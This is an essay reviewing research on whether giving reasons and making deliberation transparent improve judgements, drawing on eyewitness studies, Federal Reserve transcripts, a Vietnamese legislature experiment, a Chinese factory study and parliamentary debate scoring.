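*Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories at once. Participants watched a 44-second video of a staged robbery. Half spent five minutes describing the robber, while the others listed countries and capitals. Everyone also did a crossword for 20 minutes. They then saw eight faces, including the robber's, and could pick one or say he was not there.

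The organisers had meant the crossword to come before the description but wrote the instructions in the wrong order. They noticed before analysing any results and decided to finish that version and run the intended one as well, which let them compare the two orders. The effects in the table are differences in the percentage of people who correctly identified the robber.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Effect of describing the robber | 95% confidence interval | Original result |
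|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 | −22 points |
| Video, crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 | −25 points |

All 22 laboratories found that describing the robber just before the line-up reduced accuracy. When people described him straight after the video and then did the crossword, the effect was too small for any single laboratory to distinguish from zero and appeared only in the combined results.

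The experiment does not show which delay matters, because moving the crossword changed both how long participants waited to describe the robber and how long they then waited to view the line-up. If describing a face interferes with recognition only for a short while, the effect matters little for the police, who rarely hold a line-up immediately after taking a description. If the harm comes from describing a face some time after seeing it, it could affect most witnesses.

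Describing the robber may also have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. Among the people who failed to identify him, those who had written a description were less likely to accuse someone else and more likely to say that he was absent. This was always a mistake, because the robber was in every line-up. In a real line-up, the police may have the wrong suspect, and the same caution could then protect an innocent person. Alogna and colleagues say that experiments using line-ups without the culprit would help to distinguish caution from poorer memory.

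Putting thoughts into words does not always make people perform worse. Psychologists distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 just says the numbers as they come to mind. Someone who explains also has to say why she multiplied the tens first, which requires information she did not need for the calculation. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than those who worked in silence. Both ways of speaking tended to make the tasks take longer.

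Explaining made people better at the tasks in this analysis, but worse at judging jam and, in the short term, at recognising faces. The kind of task may account for the difference. The rules of a logic puzzle are already in words, so a solver who has to justify each move is likely to notice a bad one. Ordinary language has few words for what distinguishes one face from another, so a written description leaves out most of what a witness remembers. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparing separate sets of studies. Some psychologists also dispute that merely thinking aloud is harmless, and have found that it can hinder people on problems that need a sudden insight.

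If the explanation is right, having to give reasons should affect the charitable foundation's judgements differently depending on the question. Its staff will probably check a budget better if they have to justify each figure. But an officer who has met an applicant and must write down why he seems reliable may start to rely on his punctuality or firm handshake. She could protect her first impression by recording a score before she writes any reasons, but she might then simply defend the score. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, the people who stated a position first mostly went on to justify it.

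### When to trust a judgement without reasons

An unexplained impression is only worth protecting if it is accurate. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experienced professionals use theirs successfully. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

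Chess masters meet both conditions. So do some nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who can recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead do not meet them, because their environment has too little regularity to learn from. In such fields, Kahneman and Klein would rather rely on a formula.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between and infected the patients he picked out, so his track record would have looked excellent.

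The physician was presumably also very confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel equally certain whether or not they have had a chance to learn. An overseer can instead ask how many similar cases the expert has seen, how soon she learned the outcomes, and whether her own actions could have caused the outcomes. The expert can answer these questions without explaining her intuition.

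Kulveit's argument is weaker where people get poor feedback on their judgements. He suggests that some long-running disagreements between AI safety researchers come down to differences in taste, and compares a newcomer to a beginner watching two Go masters disagree about a position. A reader objected that a beginner can check that Go masters are experts because they have won many games, and that playing those games gave the masters many chances to correct their intuitions. Kulveit answered that researchers also have a record, in their past results and arguments. But those arguments are harder to check than wins at Go, because other researchers have to judge whether they were good.

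The foundation's officer resembles the researchers more than the Go masters. She only learns how a grant turned out years later, and she never learns what rejected applicants would have done with the money. She may still have good judgement, but she has had little opportunity to test it. If she has to give reasons for her choices, she probably risks less than a paediatrician would, because a paediatrician often learns within hours whether the baby was ill.

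## What changes when outsiders can watch how decisions are made?

A foundation officer who only has to publish her reasons for a grant can still think aloud with her colleagues in private. If donors can watch the meeting or read a full record of it, they also see what she first proposed, whom she contradicted and when she changed her mind. This transparency of process may make her prepare better, because donors will notice if she has not read the applications. It may also stop her raising a half-formed doubt that would have saved the foundation from a bad grant. Researchers have looked for such effects in mathematical models, laboratory committees, a central bank, a parliament and a factory. Most measured what people said, and only the factory study measured the results of real work.

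### Advisers who want to look able

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert whose future work depends on the principal's opinion of his ability. The principal might see the consequence of the expert's action, such as the return on an investment, or the action itself, such as which shares he bought. Prat shows that seeing the action can leave the principal worse off, because the expert then has an incentive to ignore useful private information and do whatever she would expect an able expert to do.

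Suppose an art collector pays an adviser to say whether paintings are genuine or forged. Seven in ten of the paintings dealers offer her are genuine. Half of all advisers can always tell, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Neither the collector nor the adviser knows which kind he is.

Advisers who report what they see are right 80% of the time on average, while an adviser who calls every painting genuine is right 70% of the time. Honest reports are therefore more useful to the collector, including reports that a painting is forged, even though most paintings are genuine. Out of every 100 paintings, an average adviser thinks 38 look forged, of which 24 are forgeries and 14 are genuine, so a painting that looks forged to him has a 63% chance of being a forgery.

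If the collector sees the advice but never learns whether a painting is genuine, she can judge an adviser only by what he says. When advisers report honestly, able ones say "genuine" 70% of the time and weaker ones 54%, because the weaker ones mistake 28 of the 70 genuine paintings for forgeries and only 12 of the 30 forgeries for genuine paintings. So the chance that an adviser is able is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.54), or 56%, if he says "genuine", and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.46), or 39%, if he says "forged". An adviser who wants to look able will therefore say "genuine" even when a painting looks forged to him. All the advisers do this, and they are right 70% of the time instead of the 80% they would average if they reported honestly.

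The collector also stops learning anything about the advisers, because they all give the same answer. Her estimate of the chance that any one of them is able stays at 50%. If one adviser said "forged", she would probably take this as an honest report and lower her estimate for that adviser to 39%, so no adviser gains by being the first to speak honestly.

Now suppose a laboratory later tests every painting. Able advisers are never wrong, so an adviser who is wrong must be one of the weaker ones. One who is right has a 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, chance of being able. The table shows the average estimate of his ability that an adviser can expect from the collector when a painting looks forged to him.

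| What the collector sees | If he says "genuine" | If he says "forged" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the advice | 56% | 39% |
| The advice and the test result | 23% | 39% |

With the test, honesty is better for his reputation. The laboratory does not have to test every painting. If it tests a share *r* of them, and the adviser cannot predict which, calling a suspicious painting genuine gives him an average reputation of 0.565 − 0.334*r*. When *r* is above about 0.51, this is lower than the 0.395 he gets for honesty. The collector can therefore safely watch what her adviser says if she learns the truth about slightly more than half of the paintings.

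A principal who seldom learns the results of an agent's actions may do better not to observe the actions. Prat's 2004 version of the paper works out when she gains by committing in advance not to observe them. It applies the idea to a finding that had puzzled researchers, that mutual funds consistently did better than pension funds. The model would explain this if pension funds' clients watch their managers' trades more closely, which would push the managers towards conventional choices. The two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the model.

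Conformity does no harm if the adviser's private information is poor. If advisers were right less than 70% of the time on average, the collector would want them to call every painting genuine. The prediction also depends on whether advisers know how able they are. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, point to other models in which experts do know this, and some take unusual positions when people are watching because agreeing with everybody else would not make them look clever.

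### Committees with an audience

Hiding uncertainty can do more harm in a committee than in a single adviser, because committee members have to combine what they know. Suppose one of three members is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the other two are each right 60% of the time, independently. If the weaker members admit that they are unsure and follow the first, the committee is right 90% of the time. If all three sound equally confident and vote for their own answers, the majority is right only 79% of the time. But members who admit uncertainty in front of an audience may damage their reputations.

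Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled committees whose members care about their reputations, receive private information of varying accuracy, discuss it and then vote. They predicted how members would behave under three levels of transparency and tested the main predictions in a laboratory. The predictions mostly held. Transparency made members worse at pooling their information, both in the discussion and in the vote.

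Laboratory experimenters know what information each member received, so they can tell when some of it gets lost, which researchers studying a real committee usually cannot do. But Fehrler and Hughes gave the members their information, whereas members of a real committee have to gather it, so the experiment could not have shown whether an audience makes people work harder before a meeting.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

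The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had been taping its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. The members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, found out and revealed that the staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they knew outsiders would.

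Greenspan had argued against publication. He told a congressional committee in 1993 that members tested many new ideas in discussion, rejected a lot of them and often changed their minds. He feared that making their unfinished thoughts public would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied what members said in the meetings and found evidence that publication had made them less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

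Members' spoken disagreement is more informative here than their votes. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, compiled a new dataset from the committee's 1966 to 1990 transcripts. A summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), describes lasting differences between members, for example over how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. Members still often presented a united front, which the summary attributes to the committee's internal dynamics, above all the chair's power. They were therefore already keeping much of their disagreement out of their votes before 1993, so counting only dissenting votes could easily underestimate it.

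Hansen and colleagues argue that Meade and Stasavage looked at only one of two possible effects. Publication might also make members prepare more thoroughly, because outsiders could now see who had studied the economy. Hansen and colleagues call this effect discipline. To look for both effects, they measured how much each member said and estimated how much of it dealt with each topic, using an algorithm that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. After 1993 the meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members talked more about numbers.

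The economy was also changing, which could have altered the discussion even without publication, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. The comparison is based on a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which outsiders combine what they already know about a person with each new observation. The new observation gets a weight of *e*/(*h* + *e*), where *h* is the precision of their existing knowledge and *e* is the precision of the observation. If *e* is 1, and *h* is 1 for a newcomer and 9 for a veteran, the weight is 50% for the newcomer and 10% for the veteran. If publication doubles *e*, the weights rise to 67% and 18%. The newcomer's next performance therefore matters more to her reputation, and publication raises its weight by more percentage points, so she should respond more strongly to publication, whether by preparing or by conforming.

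The researchers found signs of both. In the first part of a meeting, members discuss the state of the economy, which they can prepare for. There, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics after the change, relative to experienced members. In the second part, they discuss what to do about interest rates, which requires more improvisation. There, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

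This comparison of newer and older members only detects effects that differ with experience. If publication had made everyone equally cautious, both groups would have changed by the same amount, and the comparison would have shown no effect. Comparing meetings before and after 1993 would pick up that caution, but it would also pick up everything else that changed. The two methods complement each other, but neither gives a clean estimate of the total effect.

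Hansen and colleagues then asked whether discipline or conformity had the larger effect. They scored members' influence with a method similar to one for ranking web pages, in which a member has more influence if others, especially influential ones, take up her topics. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers conclude that newer members were contributing more information than before, and that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

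This conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign of useful information. But colleagues may also take up a topic because someone presented it well, or because it is safe to discuss on the record. Neither the score nor the measures of dissent can show whether the committee set better interest rates. Members could also have moved some arguments into private conversations before the meeting. The transcripts would then show less disagreement even if members disagreed as much as before.

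### Delegates who could lose their seats

The members of the Federal Reserve's committee were mostly protecting their reputations as experts. Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly also depend on a ruling party that influences who can stand for election and where. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) expected publicity to affect these delegates differently from politicians in a democracy. Party leaders may welcome criticism in a closed meeting because they learn from it about discontent in the provinces, but they may not want the public to hear it.

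Delegates question ministers twice a year and can use these sessions to criticise the government. Television already broadcast parts of the sessions, and the assembly put transcripts online in files of 200 pages or more, but few citizens could find out what their own delegate had said. The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a popular online newspaper, which set up a web page for each of 144 delegates chosen at random. During the June 2010 session, the newspaper updated the pages daily with each delegate's speeches and questions. A scorecard showed how many questions the delegate had asked, how many of them criticised the government, and how the delegate compared with others. Another 318 delegates had no page.

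On average, the pages had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how many of the questions were critical. The researchers then looked at internet access, since a web page exposes a delegate more if people in the province can read it. Subscriptions ranged from 0.22 to 8.63 per 100 residents. With *i* standing for this number, their most detailed model estimates the effect of a page on the number of questions, compared with the previous session, as

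0.271 − 0.179*i*.

In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, where *i* was about 8, this means about one fewer question per delegate. The share of critical questions there also fell by about 12 percentage points. But the formula gives zero when *i* is about 1.5, and the average province had fewer subscriptions than that.

In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, Anderson (2013) argues that the results support transparency. The results predict a positive effect under the conditions in which more than 80% of the delegates worked, although the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Anderson adds that delegates from provinces with more internet access tended to be more critical, and that the delegates with pages already differed from the others before the experiment.

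Anderson is right that the experiment does not show a harmful effect on most delegates. Malesky and colleagues' stronger claim, about the delegates with the most exposure, rests on a weaker comparison. They assigned the pages at random but could not assign internet access, and the two big cities differ from the rest of the country in many other ways. They adjusted for wealth, population and several other differences, but there may be others they did not measure. The estimate also depends on which earlier sessions they use for comparison. When they compared the June session with the average of the five sessions before it, the change in the number of questions per extra subscription was about a third as large.

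Some evidence suggests that delegates in well-connected provinces were choosing safer ways to be active. The assembly also debates draft laws, which delegates can comment on without confronting a minister. In these debates, delegates with pages gave more speeches where internet access was higher. If the pages had simply made them lazy or shy, they would probably have spoken less in these debates too.

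In the 2011 election, delegates with pages were 10% less likely than the others to keep their seats. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had responded to the pages. They attribute the difference mainly to party leaders, who were less likely to renominate these delegates or who moved them to districts that were harder to win.

The researchers contrast this with a study in Uganda, which held competitive elections. In a pilot analysis, Humphreys and Weinstein found that members of parliament were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions if researchers published scorecards about them. The comparison fits the idea that publicity encourages politicians to please whoever can remove them, but it cannot establish this because the countries and scorecards also differed in other ways.

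In another trial in Vietnam, *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes*, Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019) told some delegates what citizens in their province thought, told others what local firms wanted, and told a third group nothing. The delegates who learned citizens' views prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak, but the evidence on what they said was mixed. Unlike the earlier trial, this one did not publicise individual delegates, so it is not a replication. It suggests that delegates in a one-party state can respond to citizens when doing so does not draw attention to the delegates.

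Both Vietnamese trials mostly measured talk. A minister who faces fewer critical questions may run the ministry worse, but neither trial tested this.

### Hidden improvements in a factory

In a factory, output is easier to measure. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a plant in southern China with 14,000 workers, part of the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Its managers believed in visibility. They could see across factory floors the length of several football fields, workers wore hats coloured by job, and each production line displayed its hourly output on a whiteboard.

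Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so he had three Chinese-born students take jobs on the lines. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students lived in the dormitories and worked shifts of up to twelve hours, and during their breaks they described what they had seen. In eleven working days they collected about 800 hours of observations.

The other workers soon taught them to follow the posted instructions when managers or customers came near and to use a faster method otherwise. One task, for example, was to fit small metal covers with barcode stickers onto circuit boards. The instructions required workers to attach and scan the stickers one board at a time. When nobody was watching, they scanned the stickers while still on the roll and put them on a whole tray of covers in advance. One student estimated that this made attaching the stickers at least four times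 as fast.

Workers left the suggestion boxes empty. They acted as lookouts, and the open floor let them see managers coming from far away. Bernstein observed that output fell when managers supervised a line closely, because everyone switched to the slower methods.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster did not earn them more. They said the tricks helped them meet their targets but were too much trouble to explain. A woman who had worked there for nine years said workers knew what worked but could not prove it to managers: "We don't have the kind of data they want". Some of their knowledge, like the cabinetmaker's, was hard to put into words, but they could have put much of it in a report if they had had the time and expected a fair hearing.

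Managers might have had good reasons to object to some of the hidden practices. Some workers thought their protective gloves were unnecessary for many tasks and cut off the fingertips. One student noticed that the whiteboard showed exactly 240 finished units hour after hour, and suspected a worker was inventing the figures. Managers who walked past saw a tidy line meeting its target, but learned little about how it worked.

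Ten months later, Bernstein returned with two more students to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, and he asked for a curtain only to separate an experimental line from its neighbour. When it went up, a worker said they would be much more productive with curtains all round, so Bernstein tested her idea instead. He chose two of 16 lines at random and enclosed them for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained shifts with 28 others. All of them made devices that connect computers to mobile networks. The table shows their average hourly output of defect-free units.

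| Shifts | Before the curtains | With the curtains | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |

The curtained shifts gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or 11.5% of their earlier output. Bernstein puts the increase at as much as 10–15%, but his estimates that adjust for lasting differences between the lines are lower, at about 15 to 17 units, or 7–8%. A more cautious calculation, which reduced each shift's record to one average before the change and one after, gave an increase of 21 units, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 40. The curtains probably raised output, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain because only two lines had curtains.

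Workers can also speed up because they know they are being studied. Bernstein argues that this did not happen here, because output also rose on the night shift, which thought the curtains were there for the day shift's benefit. But the crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, so the night workers had also worked days, which makes the argument less conclusive.

The workers gave three reasons for the improvement, which they thought mattered about equally. They could solve small problems immediately by swapping tasks or helping at a crowded station, without being blamed for leaving their posts. They could try out new ideas before having to defend them, and the students counted 16 such innovations in the first week. They also wasted less time hiding things and dealing with visitors who wandered past to chat or pick up parts. Managers could still come in whenever they liked, but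 they now tended to have a good reason.

Some of the changes involved more than working faster. The testing software displayed its error messages in English, which most workers could not read, so they used to stop and wait for an engineer. On the first day behind the curtain, a supervisor told them to copy down the messages. He translated them with an engineering manager's help and posted the translations by the computers. Workers could then fix many of the faults themselves.

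The curtains hid how people worked but not what they produced. Managers and customers could still follow output and quality on the factory's computer system, and the analysts noticed the improvement after about a month. This resembles the case in Prat's model where the principal sees the consequences but not the actions. But the workers mainly expected complaints and interruptions if they departed from the instructions, even when it worked, whereas Prat's expert fears looking less able for using an unusual method.

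Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output would fall again. The managers did not want to disturb the lines in the busy season, and by the time it ended they were reorganising the factory for new products. The results also come from a single plant, where the company could count good units every hour. A charitable foundation that hid its discussions would have no comparable hourly count to show its donors.

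The experiment also gave privacy to groups rather than individuals. Bernstein cites a study by Mas and Moretti, who found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive colleagues could see them. Behind the curtains, the workers could still all see one another, and they asked the engineers for a large screen that showed how close they were to their target. The whiteboard with the smoothed figures stayed outside, where the managers could see it.

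## Does public deliberation produce better reasons or better decisions?

Publication seems to have made newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee more cautious, and perhaps some Vietnamese delegates too. But many political philosophers think an audience makes speakers give reasons that other people could accept, and that decisions improve as a result. Researchers have much more evidence about the effect on reasons than about the effect on decisions.

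### Why an audience might help

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has argued throughout his career that good deliberation should be public, because he thinks decisions cannot otherwise gain legitimacy. The political scientist Claudia Landwehr, whom *Public openness of deliberation* (2012) quotes, thinks people have the strongest incentive to look for reasons that apply to everyone when others are listening. She would settle for limited access, such as letting a few journalists or researchers attend a committee meeting.

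Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, describes how groups pursuing their own interests still tend to argue in public as if they were impartial. For example, a large party that wants majority voting talks about stable government, and a small party that wants proportional representation talks about democracy, without either mentioning how many seats it would gain.

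Public debate can constrain even speakers who only pretend to care about principle, an effect Elster has called the civilising force of hypocrisy. A speaker who wins an argument by appealing to a principle may have to respect it later, when it works against her interests. If the principle fits her interests too neatly, others will doubt her sincerity, so she may have to concede a little. Hypocrisy can therefore change what a group decides as well as what its members say.

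He doesn't think that all talk of the public interest is hypocritical, because nobody would gain by appealing to it if nobody cared about it. For example, after the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel preferred majority voting, and his movement could have swept the first elections under it. The movement chose a proportional system instead because it wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the communists.

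### Philadelphia and Paris

Elster compares two assemblies that wrote constitutions at almost the same time. The Federal Convention met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787. The French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of spectators.

The American delegates chose secrecy because they distrusted their own vanity. James Madison later explained that members who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it, whereas in private they could drop an opinion once they stopped believing it. Elster finds some exceptionally fine discussion and some equally hard bargaining in Madison's notes. During the dispute over small states' representation in the Senate, Gunning Bedford said that those states might find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Five days later, Gouverneur Morris replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would.

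In Paris, every speaker appealed to the public interest, and nobody bargained in the debates. But many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions. The radicals insisted on roll-call votes, which let people note their opponents' names and circulate them in the city. Elster thinks that fear of this publicity did a lot to defeat two proposals, for a second chamber and for an absolute royal veto. Delegates bargained in private instead. In late August 1789, three of them met Jean-Joseph Mounier and offered him both measures in return for several concessions, which he refused to make.

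The audience in Paris forced everyone to use impartial language, but that language became a poor guide to what the delegates thought. In Philadelphia, some delegates argued impartially without an audience. When they discussed whether new western states should have equal status, George Mason said they should not sacrifice what they knew to be right for fear of favouring states that did not yet exist.

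Elster concludes that Philadelphia had too little publicity and Paris too much, and recommends combining closed committees with open debates of the whole assembly. Two cases can't show how much of the difference between the assemblies was due to publicity. Royal troops were gathering near Versailles in July 1789 and there were angry crowds in Paris, so a delegate whose name was on a list had reason to fear violence as well as embarrassment. How long each constitution lasted is also weak evidence about secrecy. The American one is still in force and the French one lasted less than a year, but France also had ruined finances, a reluctant king and, before long, a war.

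### Posturing and compromise

The political theorist Simone Chambers accepted in 2004 that having to answer challenges can expose a bad argument. But a mass audience mostly listens rather than challenges, and a speaker who wants its support may flatter it, play on its fears or say as little as possible. *The paradox of openness, accountability and trust in legislatures*, a set of slides, quotes her view that opening a discussion to a broad audience through the mass media has "a deleterious effect on deliberation".

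In 2007, David Stasavage published a model of another problem, which arises when the audience doubts the speaker's loyalty. Suppose union members think half of all negotiators are secretly on the employer's side. Those negotiators recommend every offer. Half of all offers are fair, and the loyal negotiators know which. If they recommend only the fair ones, then 50 disloyal and 25 loyal negotiators out of every 100 will say "accept", so a negotiator who says it has a one-in-three chance of being loyal. One who says "reject" is certainly loyal. A loyal negotiator who cares enough about his reputation will therefore say "reject" even when the offer is fair. Once all the loyal negotiators do this, the members learn nothing about the offer from any negotiator's recommendation.

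When negotiators talk in private, loyal ones can admit that an offer is fair, but disloyal ones can accept a bad offer without the members they represent hearing what they said. Secrecy therefore serves members better when they have good reason to trust their negotiators or can judge the final deal for themselves.

Privacy can also make it easier to trade concessions. A party that gives way on one issue may look weak until people see what it got in return. The Spanish politicians who wrote the constitution of 1978 kept their committee's proceedings secret and barred parties from presenting complete drafts. They could then trade concessions on the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy, and reached broad consensus. In 1931, by contrast, a small majority had imposed a constitution on its opponents. A report from the American Political Science Association, described by the news site IVN,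 also argues that private meetings help opponents understand each other.

Negotiators can reach an agreement at the expense of people who are not in the room, so an agreement is not necessarily a good decision. Pitseys examines the 2010 and 2011 negotiations over Belgium's state reform in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*. He grants that publicity can encourage conformity and crude rhetoric, but argues that nobody can show that these effects are worse than the effects of negotiating in private.

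### Lobbyists in Stockholm and Brussels

Daniel Naurin's *Backstage behaviour?* (2007) tests Elster's claim on business lobbyists, who have an obvious interest of their own to promote. It compares lobbyists in Sweden and the European Union who worked under different degrees of transparency. If an audience civilises people, lobbyists should use more public-spirited arguments when outsiders are watching. But theories of negotiation predict that openness will make problems harder to solve and drive the two sides further apart.

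Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Stockholm and Brussels about a set of scenarios. He also obtained previously confidential lobbying letters, so he could check what lobbyists wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. The results supported the negotiation theories, but they also gave some support to the other side, because lobbyists did not simply state their demands in private. Naurin concludes in *Deliberation behind closed doors* that even in private they had to adapt to the norms of the people they were addressing.

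One likely reason is that officials have to justify their decisions to colleagues and ministers, and a letter that only says a rule would cut a company's profits does not help them do that. In public, the lobbyist's clients are also listening, and they want to hear him fight for them.

Elster's claim therefore needs a correction. People may have to give impartial reasons whenever they need to persuade somebody who does not share their interests, even a single official in a closed room. An audience made up mainly of the speaker's own supporters may even weaken that pressure. But Naurin's evidence concerns the arguments lobbyists use and does not show whether officials made better rules after hearing them.

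### Scoring a debate

In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) developed the Discourse Quality Index to compare the quality of many debates. They based it on Habermas's account of ideal discussion. Coders divide the record of a debate into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They use seven scales to score only the speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not do.

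| What the coders judge | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: the speaker gives no reason | 3: the speaker gives at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: the speaker refers to the interests of particular groups | 2: the speaker appeals to the good of most people or of the worst off |
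| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: the speaker makes only negative comments | 2: the speaker makes at least one positive comment |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0: the speaker makes only negative comments | 2: the speaker makes at least one positive comment |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker sticks to a position | 2: the speaker proposes a compromise on the matter under debate |

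Coders can record both kinds of content, because many speeches mention a particular group as well as the common good.

The researchers tried the index on a debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. One member asked the government to continue supporting a Welsh scheme but gave no reason, and scored 0 for justification. Another suggested that parents who could claim a childcare allowance without receipts might spend it on washing machines. She scored 1, because she offered no argument or evidence that they would. David Rendel wanted separate taxation for men and women, which he said would help abused women find the courage to leave home. This linked the proposal to a benefit, so he scored 2. Beverley Hughes scored 3 for giving three reasons why fathers should also have family-friendly working hours.

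Two coders scored the 56 speeches that contained demands, and they agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. Some judgements were easy, such as those on constructive politics, where both coders gave every speech 0 because no speaker offered a compromise. They agreed on the level of justification for only 73% of speeches. For justification, the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.615, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders were two of the paper's authors, so people who had not helped design the index might agree less often.

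The index rates speeches, not the merit of the decision. Rendel's score does not depend on whether separate taxation helps abused women to leave. A speech with two complete arguments scores 3 even if their premises are false, which is higher than the 2 given to a speech with one decisive argument.

Habermas also wanted speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because coders cannot observe it. The ministers who tax sugary drinks because they own shares in a rival company could score highly for their speeches about childhood obesity. Researchers can therefore learn something from the index about how legible a group's reasoning is, but very little about whether it is faithful.

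Even as a measure of discussion, it has problems. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, acknowledge that coders can agree on the scores even if the scores don't capture what philosophers mean by deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have no threshold for what counts as a high or low score. They therefore use an unusually good debate, from a closed committee of the Swiss parliament, as a benchmark for others.

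### What public and closed debates scored

Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, in *Deliberative Politics in Action*, used the index to test whether talk in parliaments has political consequences. They summarise their results in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005). Deliberation was better when the public could not watch, mainly because members treated one another with more respect. It was also better in second chambers, in presidential systems, in countries whose institutions encourage consensus, and on less polarising issues.

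However, committee meetings are also smaller than plenary debates, and they often take place before the parties have fixed their positions. By the time a bill reaches a plenary debate, members may have little reason to concede anything, whether or not anyone is watching. The comparison is consistent with an audience making people less respectful, but it does not isolate the effect of the audience.

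Culture is a less likely explanation. Some scholars have claimed that people in Latin cultures hold strong opinions about everything and listen less. Pedrini (2015), in *Does Culture Matter for Deliberation?*, compared German, French, Italian and Romansh speakers in committee and plenary debates of the Swiss parliament and found that they behaved much alike. The quality of their discussion depended much more on the setting than on language group. The proportion of minority-language speakers also had some influence on respect, appeals to the common good and how often members asked clarifying questions.

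Steiner and colleagues studied decisions in a single body, the committee that settles disputes between the two chambers of the German parliament, so that they could separate the effects of good discussion from those of the institutions that encourage it. They report that unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions typically followed high-quality debates, but that the quality of the debate had almost no effect on how egalitarian the decisions were.

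Cause and effect may be reversed in the first result, because people who are close to agreement find it easier to be respectful. Unanimity is also a weak sign of a good decision, because a group can be unanimously wrong. The second result uses a standard that many people would reject, since whether an egalitarian decision is better depends on one's politics. Neither result shows whether good discussion helped the committee achieve its goals.

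Gerber and Mueller studied a different kind of success, whether a proposal wins the vote. In the Swiss canton of Glarus, citizens gather outdoors once a year to debate and vote on laws. The political elite justified its demands better than ordinary citizens did, although both were about equally respectful. A really good speech by a citizen, or by a member of the elite who opposed the cantonal parliament, helped a proposal succeed. The parliament's proposals did better when its side had the stronger arguments. This suggests that reasons can sway a public vote. But good proposals may also be easier to defend, and a law that wins the vote may still not work.

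### When there is a right answer

Parliaments rarely face questions whose answers researchers can check, but psychologists can set such questions. One of the best known is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

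The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to college students. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

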